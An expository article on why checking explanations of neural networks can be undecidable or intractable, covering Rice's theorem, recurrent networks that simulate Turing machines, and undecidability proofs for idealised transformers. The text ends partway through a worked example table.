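# Computability limits on verifying explanations of neural networks

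## What does it mean to check an explanation of a neural network?

An explanation of a neural network is a claim about how or why the network produces its outputs. The claim might be that certain pixels determine how an image classifier labels a picture, or that a small group of components inside a language model does a particular job. People need such explanations because nobody writes the steps a network carries out. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is a very large formula, and checking an explanation means determining whether a mathematical claim about that formula is true. Proofs in computability theory, the study of which questions a step-by-step procedure can answer at all, show that no procedure can check certain kinds of explanation in every case. Proofs in complexity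 theory, the study of how much time and memory such procedures need, show that checking other kinds can take impractically long, though many of these proofs rest on unproven conjectures.

### Networks

The basic part of a network is a unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum z. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), that function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into 0. A multilayer perceptron takes a fixed number of inputs and stacks units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

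A transformer, the design behind large language models, takes a sequence as input, such as text split into short pieces called tokens. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and its layers alternate between two operations. Attention updates the numbers at each position with a weighted average of information from other positions, where the weights depend on the contents of those positions. A small multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately. Theorists often study an idealised transformer whose input may have any length. An algorithm can in principle check all 2^n possible inputs to a multilayer perceptron with n yes-or-no inputs, but it cannot check every input to an idealised transformer, because there are infinitely many.

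Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight of a network they study, can compute its output on any input, and can alter any part of it with perfect precision, yet still do not understand it. On the paper's account, an explanation is a kind of compression, shorter than the thing it explains and in a form that helps a person understand it. An explanation needs checking because a shorter description can be wrong.

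### From explanation to claim

The explanation "the classifier looked at the ears" can't be checked yet, because it doesn't specify what would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that explains networks by their internal causal mechanisms. In practice, making an explanation falsifiable means restating it as a sentence about the network that is either true or false.

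*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers. An author asks why a paper was rejected, and the editor replies that it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it mattered. The editor is claiming that the system rejects every paper with those two features, so a single accepted paper with 12 pages in 10-point font would refute the explanation.

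Explanatory claims differ in what it takes to settle them. A local claim concerns one input or a listed set of inputs, for example that the system's verdicts on 500 particular papers all agree with a simple rule. Running the network on those 500 papers settles it. A global claim concerns all possible inputs, including papers nobody has written, and no set of runs settles it unless the set covers every input. The editor's reply is a global claim, even though it answers a question about one paper. Barceló and colleagues call such explanations local because they start from one verdict, but their truth still depends on the system's behaviour on a vast number of other inputs. A minimality claim is that no simpler explanation exists, for example that neither page count alone nor any other single feature would have been enough. To establish a minimality claim, a checker has to rule out every simpler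 explanation.

### A network with three inputs

The network f(x1, x2, x3) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has a single unit, and each input is 0 or 1. Its output is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The input x3 has no effect.

On the input (0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and someone proposes "x1 = 0" as the explanation. This means that if x1 = 0, the output is 0 whatever x2 and x3 are. Barceló and colleagues call each way of filling in the free features a completion, and here there are four. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 is −1 when x2 = 0 and 0 when x2 = 1, regardless of x3. ReLU turns both sums into 0, so the claim is true for all four completions, and "x1 = 0" is known in the literature as a sufficient reason for the output.

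It is also as small as a sufficient reason can be. The only smaller candidate is the empty one, which would be sufficient only if f were 0 on every input, and f is not 0 at (1, 1, 0). But "x2 = 0" is an equally small and true explanation of the same output, so showing that an explanation is minimal does not show that it is the only right one.

With n free features, trying every combination takes 2^n runs. Twenty free features need about a million runs, and three hundred need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. For a single unit, one run is enough. Setting each free feature with a positive weight to 1 and each with a negative weight to 0 makes the sum as large as possible, so if the output is 0 in that case, it is 0 in every case. This shortcut fails when units are arranged in layers, because one feature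 can then raise the sums of some units and lower those of others. Much of the theory is about whether any other shortcut can replace it.

Suppose a tester runs f only on inputs where x1 and x2 happen to be equal. The results fit three explanations equally well: that f copies x1, that f copies x2, and the true one, that f outputs 1 when both are 1. The evidence therefore doesn't determine which explanation is correct. This problem is different from a shortage of computing power, and here two more runs, on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), would resolve it.

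Two networks can give the same output on every input but compute it differently. The network g(x1, x2, x3) = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) has the same output as f on all eight inputs, but it computes that output by subtracting one unit's value from another's. The explanation "The network adds x1 and x2 and compares the sum with a threshold" is therefore true of f and false of g. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. They define explanatory faithfulness over a stated distribution of data, so a claim about mechanism also needs a stated set of inputs. It may be local (the values match on these samples) or global (they match on every input).

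### Finding and checking

Finding an explanation and checking it are separate tasks, and either can be the harder one. A person might guess "x1 = 0" at a glance, or software might propose it, but the source of an explanation does not affect whether it is true or how hard it is to check.

Proving that a solution is the best possible can take far more work than checking that it is valid, as a route-planning case retold in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* shows. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could confirm that the tour visits each place once and add up its length. By June 2003, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. They closed the remaining gap of 69 units on 20 May 2004, proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. The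 full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. The work went into ruling out shorter tours, just as proving that an explanation of a network is minimal requires ruling out smaller explanations.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes an algorithm as "a precisely specified list of instructions". Mathematicians need a more exact definition to prove that no algorithm does a certain job, and they usually use the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square, and a finite table of rules determines, from the current state and symbol alone, what it prints, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. The tape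 never runs out and there is no time limit. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, nobody can strictly prove this, because it equates an informal notion with a formal one, but nobody has found a counterexample.

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked about every member of a class, such as "is this number prime?" or "does this network output 0 on every input?" It is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every member. A question about one particular network is never undecidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Questions about the outputs of multilayer perceptrons with n inputs, each 0 or 1, are also decidable, because an algorithm can try all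 2^n combinations. A problem can be undecidable only if something in it is unbounded, such as the length of the inputs.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. (Turing's 1936 question was slightly different, namely whether a machine will go on printing digits forever.) To prove that the halting problem is undecidable, suppose a program H takes any program p and any input w, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p halts on w. We could then build a program D that takes a program p and runs H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H reports that p halts, D loops forever. If H reports that p does not halt, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H reports that it halts, and stops if H reports that it does not. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.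 Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that the real numbers cannot all fit in one list. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of what a program computes.

The failure is one-sided, and this carries over to explanations. Running a program will eventually show that it halts, if it does, but no amount of waiting will show that it never halts. Similarly, one can test a global claim about a network with unlimited inputs by checking the inputs one at a time, shortest first. If the claim is false, the search will eventually find a counterexample, provided that each run finishes, but if the claim is true, the search will continue forever without confirming it.

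### Questions that cost too much

For decidable problems, the issue is how much time an algorithm needs to solve them. Complexity theorists usually measure this by the worst case, which is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of a given length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives polynomial time as the usual standard for a feasible algorithm, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is intractable if algorithms for it exist but none runs in polynomial time.

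Complexity classes group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Several correspond to patterns of "there exists" and "for all", and each pattern matches a question about the three-input network. In the table, an "easy test" takes polynomial time, like a single run of a network. The letters y and z stand for objects of polynomial length.

| Class | Form of the question | Example for f |
|---|---|---|
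| P | An algorithm answers it in polynomial time | Is the output on (0, 1, 1) equal to 0? Yes. |
| NP | Does there exist a y that passes an easy test? | Can changing at most k features of (0, 0, 0) change the output? Yes for k = 2, no for k = 1. |
| coNP | Do all y pass an easy test? | Does x1 = 0 force the output 0, whatever x2 and x3 are? Yes. |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Does there exist a y such that all z pass an easy test? | Do some k features of (0, 0, 0) force its output? Yes for k = 1, no for k = 0. |
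| #P | How many y pass an easy test? | With x1 = 1, how many completions give the output 1? Two of four. |

All of these questions are trivial for a network this small. The complexity classes describe how the required computation grows with network size, across all networks of a given type.

Two larger classes also appear in work on networks. NEXPTIME has the same "there exists" pattern as NP, but y may be exponentially long and testing it may take exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve using exponential memory, with no limit on time.

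A "yes" answer to an NP question has a certificate, the y itself, which anyone can check quickly. For a coNP question, the "no" answer has the certificate. If x1 = 0 did not force the output, a single completion that changes the output would prove it. A true "for all" claim has no such obvious certificate, and if NP and coNP are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, then for the hardest problems in coNP some true claims have no short, easily checked proof of any kind. Someone with a correct global explanation may therefore have no quick way to convince anyone else. Minimality claims are even harder to certify. "No set of fewer than k features forces the output" means that every set of fewer than k features has a completion that changes the output, which is the complement of a Σ₂ᵖ question.

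### Reductions, and what hardness means

Nearly all proofs of hardness use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who could solve B could then solve A, so if A is undecidable, B is too. If the translation runs in polynomial time and A is intractable, B is also intractable. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

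The small network f can serve as a part in such a translation. On 0/1 inputs, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes "x1 and x2", 1 − x computes "not x", and every formula of propositional logic can be built from "and" and "not". A formula therefore translates, piece by piece, into a multilayer perceptron of roughly the same size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true, and Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that it is NP-complete. Deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is therefore NP-hard, and deciding whether it outputs 0 on every input is coNP-hard.

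If P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but whether they differ was still an open question in December 2026. (Mathematicians have proved unconditionally that problems complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE have no such algorithm.) In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted a stronger assumption that had been common, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time exponential in the number n of variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes both results. The algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n, and neither is meant for actual use. A related conjecture about unrestricted formulas, which *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) calls the Satisfiability Hypothesis, has not been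 refuted. "NP-hard" therefore does not mean "needs exponential time", and the figure of 2^n is the time it takes to try every completion, which no one has proved necessary.

Hardness proofs of this kind also apply only to the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, but leave open whether the networks people train are among the hard ones. For example, the travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, yet researchers have solved an instance with nearly 25,000 places in Sweden.

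### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it approves only true claims, and complete if it approves every true claim. A checker that approves any claim that passes tests on a sample of inputs is complete but not sound, because true claims always pass but some false ones do too.

A checker that works with ranges has the opposite fault. It records that a free feature lies between 0 and 1, instead of trying both values, and computes the range each unit can then have. For example, it might check whether x2 = 0 forces the output 0. For f, the sum x1 + 0 − 1 lies between −1 and 0, so the output is 0 and the checker approves the claim. For g, both ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 − 0) lie between 0 and 1, so the checker can conclude only that their difference lies between −1 and 1. It can't approve the claim, although the two terms are always equal and the claim is true. This method is fast and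 sound but incomplete, and its result for the same claim depends on how the network computes the function.

Trying every completion is sound and complete but takes 2^n runs. No checker can be sound, complete and polynomial-time for a coNP-hard class of claims unless P = NP. If the class is undecidable, no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete, however long it runs.

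## Does Rice's theorem apply to neural networks and their explanations?

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial extensional property of programs. The theorem applies to certain idealised networks with unlimited precision and to explanations that concern only what those networks output, but not directly to explanations of how a network produces its outputs.

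### The theorem and its proof

A program computes a partial function, which is undefined on any input where the program runs forever. Two programs compute the same partial function if they halt on the same inputs and give the same output on each of them. A property of programs is extensional if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. For example, outputting 0 on every input is an extensional property. Containing fewer than 100 instructions is intensional, meaning not extensional, because adding instructions that do nothing makes a program longer without changing the function it computes. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

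The proof turns a checker for such a property into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm C always decides correctly whether a program outputs 0 on every input. To find out whether some program a halts on an input i, write a new program t that takes an input x and does two things:

1. It runs a on i and discards the result.
2. It outputs 0.

If a halts on i, then t reaches the second step and outputs 0 on every input x. If a runs forever on i, then t never outputs anything. C's output on t would therefore show whether a halts on i. C would give this output even if t runs forever, because C only has to examine the text of t and, by assumption, always finishes. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, C cannot exist.

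For any other non-trivial extensional property P, only the second step changes. Suppose a program that never halts on any input lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for "not P", which is decidable exactly when P is.) Because P is non-trivial, some program b has P. The second step of t is now to run b on x and output the result. If a halts on i, t computes the same function as b, so t has P. If a does not halt on i, t computes the same function as the program that never halts, so t lacks P. A checker for P would therefore again solve the halting problem.

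### What the proof needs

The argument relies on extensionality when it concludes that t has P because b does. The two programs have different code, so this conclusion would not follow if P were a property of the code. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the example of a Turing machine having exactly n states, a non-trivial property that an algorithm can decide by counting the states. Adding finitely many machines to a non-trivial extensional property does not make it decidable. If it did, an algorithm could exclude the added machines and decide the original property, which is impossible.

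The argument also depends on t belonging to the class of programs in question, whatever a is. The usual way to guarantee this is to require that the class contain a program for every partial computable function, and that algorithms can translate Turing machines into programs in the class and back. Logicians call a numbered list of programs with these features an acceptable numbering.

Multilayer perceptrons with n yes-or-no inputs do not meet this requirement, because they cannot run an arbitrary program as a first step. A class of networks that always finish does not meet it either, even if their inputs can be arbitrarily long. In such a class, "outputs 0 on the input 0" is extensional and usually non-trivial, but running the network once decides it. For programs in general, Rice's theorem makes even this claim about a single input undecidable, because the run may never end. A transformer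 that takes a text and gives one answer always finishes, so undecidability results about such transformers need their own proofs.

### How a recurrent network can imitate a Turing machine

In a recurrent network, the units' outputs feed back in as inputs at the next step. The same weights can therefore process a sequence of any length, and the network can go on computing after its input has ended. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine. Their units use a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns smaller numbers into 0 and turns larger ones into 1. Two ReLUs give the same function, since σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). All units update together by the rule

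x(t + 1) = σ(A x(t) + b₁u₁(t) + b₂u₂(t) + c),

where x(t) is the list of unit values at step t, A is a table of weights, b₁, b₂ and c are lists of constants, u₁ carries the input bits, and u₂ is 1 as long as the input lasts.

The difficulty is to fit an unlimited tape into a fixed number of units. Siegelmann and Sontag store it in the digits of the units' values. They cut the tape at the square the machine is reading, which gives two stacks (a stack is a list that grows and shrinks only at its top end). Each stack becomes a single fraction q written in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. An empty stack is 0. The network can then operate on a stack with simple arithmetic:

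| Operation | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Put bit s on top | q/4 + (2s + 1)/4 |
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) |
| Remove the top bit s | 4q − (2s + 1) |
| Test whether the stack is empty | σ(4q), which is 0 if it is empty and 1 if not |

For example, a stack with 1 on top of 0 is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading the top bit gives σ(13/4 − 2) = σ(5/4) = 1, which is correct. Removing that bit leaves 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, the code for a stack containing only 0.

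The network needs only a constant number of steps for each step of the Turing machine, and 1,058 units are enough for a universal network, which can run any program supplied as input. However, each stored bit adds two binary digits to a unit's value, so a tape holding a million bits requires about two million digits of precision, and no fixed number of digits is enough for every computation.

A Turing machine can in turn simulate any of these networks, because all their values are rational. Since Turing machines and these networks can each be translated into the other, Rice's theorem applies to the networks. It does not apply if the units can take only the values 0 and 1. A network of N such units has at most 2^N states, so it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. A recurrent network on real hardware is also a finite automaton, because it stores each number in a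 fixed number of bits.

### A version of Rice's theorem for "RNN machines"

Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for a model they designed themselves, the RNN machine (RNN stands for recurrent neural network). It has an infinite row of registers, each of which is empty or holds a natural number, and a finite list of instructions. Four of the instructions come from the abacus, an older model of computation equivalent to the Turing machine:

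- stop;
- set a register to 0;
- add 1 to a register, or jump to a given instruction if the register is empty;
- subtract 1 from a register, or jump if it doesn't hold a positive number.

Three more instructions do the arithmetic of a neural network. One adds two lists of rational numbers, another multiplies a list by a table of weights, and the third applies ReLU to every number in a list. Each rational number takes up three registers, one each for its sign, numerator and denominator.

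Dantsin and Wolpert then show that RNN machines give an acceptable numbering. An abacus can imitate the three arithmetic instructions, so a Turing machine can do anything an RNN machine does. An RNN machine can also do anything an abacus does, because it has all the abacus's instructions. It only has to convert its input from a sequence of vectors into a natural number at the start, and convert the answer back at the end. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so every non-trivial extensional property of RNN machines is undecidable.

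The theorem is correct, but it does not depend on the model's neural operations. The second half of the proof uses only the registers and jumps of the abacus. The theorem would still hold if one deleted vector addition, multiplication by weights and ReLU from the model, or replaced them with instructions for sorting lists. An ordinary recurrent network has neither unlimited registers nor jump instructions, and it applies the same update at every step. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof is therefore better evidence about networks, because it obtains memory and branching from weighted sums and σ alone.

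The paper's examples are still useful because they show that many practical questions are extensional. One is robustness, which Dantsin and Wolpert define as continuity, meaning that the output changes as little as one likes if the change to the input is small enough. Another is the quality of a clustering. A network with finitely many possible outputs sorts its inputs into groups, and standard measures of how compact and well separated the groups are depend only on the sorting. Dantsin and Wolpert also point out that their result does not prevent algorithms from testing such properties in restricted classes of networks, just as Rice's original theorem has not prevented people from verifying software.

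### Reverse engineering a circuit

An explanation of a mechanism should allow someone to change the mechanism in a predictable way. Gurushankar and Grover (2021) make this idea precise in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, mainly with brains in mind. They model a circuit as a finite network of nodes, each of which stores one symbol from a set S. At every step, each node computes a new symbol from its own symbol, the symbols of the nodes connected to it, and at most one input symbol. An intervention changes the function that one node computes at one step.

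To count as having reverse-engineered a circuit, an investigator must produce a program of at most M bits. Given any target from an agreed list of behaviours, the program must output the smallest set of interventions that produces that behaviour, or "no solution" if more than L interventions are needed. The program may test up to Q sets of interventions on the circuit. The length limit is meant to exclude a giant table of answers.

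Some circuits meet this standard easily. Gurushankar and Grover describe a square grid of N × N nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal. Altering |i − j| nodes that link the diagonal to the node in row i and column j makes the message come out at that node. A program that works out which nodes to alter needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of N.

Their main theorem is that no algorithm can produce such a program for every circuit if S is infinite and the nodes may compute any computable function. The proof relies on the fact that when a circuit already behaves as desired, the smallest set of interventions is empty. An algorithm that always led to the smallest set would therefore determine whether a circuit has the target behaviour. Having that behaviour is an extensional property, and circuits of this kind can simulate Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, so Rice's theorem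 rules out such an algorithm.

This result about mechanisms is weaker than the definition might suggest. The undecidability comes from recognising what a circuit does, and the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find the right node to alter once someone knows that. The undecidability doesn't depend on the length limit, because the theorem allows a program of any size, but it does require the set S to be infinite. If S is finite, every circuit is a finite automaton, and Gurushankar and Grover note that their problem becomes decidable. They also see no natural reason to look for the smallest set of changes in an artificial network, where editing many nodes is easy, whereas in a brain each site might require surgery.

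### Claims about mechanism

Most claims in mechanistic interpretability are intensional. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the field's aim as finding a short algorithmic process that explains how a model makes its decisions on a task. They add that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers do not share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Without such a definition there is no decision problem, and with one, decidability depends on the claim.

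The networks f and g from the previous section have the same outputs, but only f adds x1 and x2 and compares the sum with a threshold. Rice's theorem does not cover properties like this one, which can differ between networks with the same outputs. An algorithm can decide many such properties by reading the weights, including whether a network has fewer than 1,000 units and whether any chain of non-zero weights connects a given input to the output. These remain decidable even for recurrent networks with unlimited precision, because the weights form a finite list.

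Other claims about mechanism are undecidable for separate reasons. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no algorithm can determine whether a given unit ever takes the value 0 for every network of the kind they study, because the halting problem reduces to this question. Gurushankar and Grover prove a similar result about whether any input makes a given node store a non-zero value. They build a circuit that imitates a Turing machine and whose output node becomes active exactly when the machine accepts its input. Deciding whether the node is ever active would therefore mean deciding whether the machine accepts any input, which is a standard undecidable problem. Both questions concern a network's internals, and two networks with the same outputs can have different answers. Interpretability researchers make related claims when they propose that a unit responds only to a certain kind of input.

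Logicians have also extended Rice's theorem to some intensional properties. Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, prove a generalisation that they use to study how much time and memory programs need. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) describe an earlier approach by Asperti, which considers properties that two programs must either both have or both lack if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate. Such a property may depend on speed, but it cannot distinguish two programs that compute the same function equally fast by different steps, so Asperti's approach does not cover the difference between "adds and compares" and "subtracts one unit from another".

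Knowledge of a mechanism can also establish a claim about behaviour. If the output unit has a bias of 0 and every weight leading into it is 0, the network outputs 0 on every input. An algorithm can check whether this condition holds, and if it does, the claim is proved for every input without running the network. Rice's theorem implies only that no condition an algorithm can check is met by exactly those networks with the extensional property of outputting 0 on every input. A sound checker that always finishes will therefore miss some networks that have this property for a less obvious reason, but a better understanding of mechanisms may allow researchers to extend the checker to more of them.

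### When the explanation is a simpler program

An explanation may also be a short program p that supposedly gives the same output as the network on every input. The claim that the network and p compute the same function is extensional, even if p was found by studying the network's internal parts. Rice's theorem therefore makes such claims undecidable for any class of networks that meets its conditions.

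Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a direct proof in which the proposed explanation is about as simple as possible. Their networks are language models, which at each step assign a probability to every next symbol and to stopping. The explanation is a single-state automaton that at each step writes the letter "a" with probability 1/2 or stops with probability 1/2, so it produces a string of n letters with probability 1/2^(n+1).

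Given a Turing machine and an input, Marzouk and de la Higuera construct a ReLU network that simulates the machine. The network's score for "a" is the value of a unit that stays at 0 until the machine halts and then becomes 1. Its score for stopping is always 0. While both scores are 0, each option has probability 1/2, as in the automaton. If the machine halts, the score for "a" rises to 1 and its probability to 2/3. The automaton therefore correctly describes the network on all strings exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that in every case.

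A simple explanation can be as hard to check as a complicated one. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves a similar result for comparing two recurrent networks, and contrasts them with deterministic weighted automata, which are finite automata that give each string a numerical weight. An algorithm can compare two of these automata in time proportional to the size of the alphabet times the cube of their total number of states. Replacing a network with an automaton therefore makes later questions much easier to answer, but someone still has to show that the automaton matches the network.

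If the claim covers only strings of up to m symbols, there are finitely many strings to compare, so the problem is decidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is still EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. One reason is that even a value of m with only a few digits can allow very long strings. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXP-hard problem, and this doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

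### One network and every network

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that gives the right answer for a particular program. Fox warns against taking the theorem to mean, as people sometimes do, that nobody can establish what a particular program does. Mathematicians know, for instance, that 3-SAT belongs to NP, although no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program solves a problem in NP.

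If a question about networks is undecidable, every proposed checker gives a wrong answer or none at all on some network. A different checker may handle that network correctly, and no single network makes every checker fail. Undecidability also requires an infinite class of networks. Any yes-or-no question about a single network, or about a finite list such as all the networks trained so far, is decidable.

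A related limit on proofs does apply to individual networks. If a system of axioms and rules proves only true statements and a computer can check its proofs, then there is at least one network of Siegelmann and Sontag's kind for which the system can neither prove nor disprove that the network outputs 0 on every input. Otherwise, an algorithm could decide the question for every such network by searching through all possible proofs, but no algorithm can decide it. A stronger system of axioms can settle the question for that network, and the argument gives no reason to expect that anyone would train it.

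## Can an algorithm decide what a transformer does on every possible input?

No algorithm can decide, for every transformer that reads a text and gives a single yes-or-no answer, whether there is any text to which it answers "yes". Three proofs published since 2024 establish this for different idealised transformers. All three assume that texts can have any length and that the arithmetic becomes more precise as texts get longer. Rice's theorem does not directly cover these transformers because they always finish.

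### The emptiness problem

A transformer accepts a text if it answers "yes" and rejects it otherwise. The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given transformer rejects every text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the complementary problem, satisfiability, which is to decide whether the transformer accepts at least one text. They chose it because it underlies practical questions about both verification and explanation.

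One example is the safety property that a transformer accepts a text only if a value from a list V directly follows every key from a list K. The property fails if the transformer accepts a single text in which a key lacks its value. Another example is a proposed explanation of a spam filter, that a certain set of suspicious words is enough to make it reject a message, whatever else the message contains. This is a sufficient reason, applied to texts, and it is wrong if the filter accepts a single message containing all of those words.

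The simplest case of checking either an explanation or a safety property is emptiness, the question of whether the transformer rejects every text. If the proposed set of words is empty, the explanation is that the filter rejects every message. If no text can meet the condition in a safety property, the property holds only if the transformer accepts nothing. If the explanation is a simpler program that always prints "no", it matches the transformer exactly when the transformer rejects every text. A checker that could settle all claims of any one of these kinds could therefore also decide emptiness.

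### A transformer that checks tilings

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange start from a tiling puzzle. Each instance has a finite set of tile types, a starting tile, a final tile, and rules for which tiles may go side by side and which may go one above the other. The tiles must fill a triangle with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, three in row 2 and so on, with the starting tile at the top and the final tile at the right-hand end of the last row. The question is whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some height.

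No algorithm answers this for every set of rules, because a tiling can record the run of a Turing machine. Row i describes the tape after i steps. The triangle is wide enough because a machine that starts at the left end of an empty tape can change at most i squares in i steps. Each tile describes three neighbouring squares. The side-by-side rule makes adjacent tiles agree where they overlap, and the vertical rule makes each row follow from the one above by the machine's rules. The final tile stands for halting, so an algorithm that solved the puzzle for every set of rules would also solve the halting problem.

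A triangle of tiles can be written out row by row as a text. For any set of tiling rules, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange construct a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the texts that encode a correct tiling. The initial representation of each token contains its tile type, its position i, the sum 1 + 2 + … + i, and a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The transformer uses hard attention, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. A small ReLU network helps compute the scores.

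The fifth token of the text belongs in row 2, column 1, counting both from 0. The transformer processes it as follows:

1. The first layer attends to every position j for which 1 + … + j is at most 5 − 1 = 4. These are positions 1 and 2, with sums 1 and 3. Only position 1 has the marker, so the average of the marker is 1/2, and its reciprocal is the row number, 2.
2. The second layer attends to the position j for which j × 1/2 = 1. This is position 2, where the stored sum is 3. The column number is 5 − 1 − 3 = 1.
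3. The third layer attends to the previous token, the next token and the token at position 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, which is directly below in the triangle. ReLU networks output 0 if the tiles fit together and a positive number if they don't.
4. The fourth layer averages these error values over the whole text, and the transformer accepts only if the result is 0.

A transformer built this way accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Satisfiability and emptiness are therefore both undecidable for this class of transformers.

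Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is still undecidable when precision is limited. Their result covers log-precision transformers, which theorists often study and in which the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Unlike Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks, the transformer does not have to store the tape, because the text contains the whole record of the computation and the transformer only has to check it. The largest number it needs is the sum of all the positions, which fits in 39 bits for a text of a million tokens.

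Two features make the construction less like the transformers people use. Its code for position i includes the sum 1 + 2 + … + i, and it relies on hard attention. Practical transformers use softmax attention, which gives a position with score s a weight proportional to e^s, so every position has some influence. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether their results also hold for softmax.

### Transformers that only count

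Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, answered this question for a much simpler design. Their transformers have no positional encoding, so a token's initial representation does not depend on its position. They also have no masking, the usual restriction that stops a position from attending to later ones. The output of such a transformer depends only on how many times each token occurs, so it cannot distinguish "ab" from "ba".

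The construction uses uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight. Softmax does this when all scores are equal, so the construction works for both softmax and hard attention. Each token starts as a list of zeros with a single 1 that identifies it. Averaging these lists over the text gives the frequency of every token. If a text has n tokens plus an end marker, and the token a occurs A times, the frequency of a is A/(n + 1).

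The transformer multiplies counts by combining ReLU with a second average. Suppose every position already holds the same number y between 0 and 1, and let u be 1 at positions with the token a and 0 elsewhere. Then ReLU(y − (1 − u)) equals y at the a's and 0 elsewhere. Averaging this over the text gives y × A/(n + 1), where A is the number of a's and n + 1 is the number of positions. If y = A/(n + 1), the result is A²/(n + 1)². Each further layer can multiply by one more count.

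For example, one transformer accepts a text with A a's and B b's exactly when A² − 2B² = 1. The end marker occurs once in every text, so the square of its frequency, 1/(n + 1)², can stand for the constant 1. After the second layer, a ReLU network computes D = (A² − 2B² − 1)/(n + 1)². It then subtracts the absolute value of D, which is ReLU(D) + ReLU(−D), from 1/(n + 1)². The transformer accepts if the result is positive.

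| Step | 3 a's and 2 b's | 2 a's and 1 b |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, including the end marker | 6 | 4 |
| Frequencies of a, b and the end marker | 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 | 2/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Their squares | 9/36, 4/36, 1/36 | 4/16, 1/16, 1/16 |
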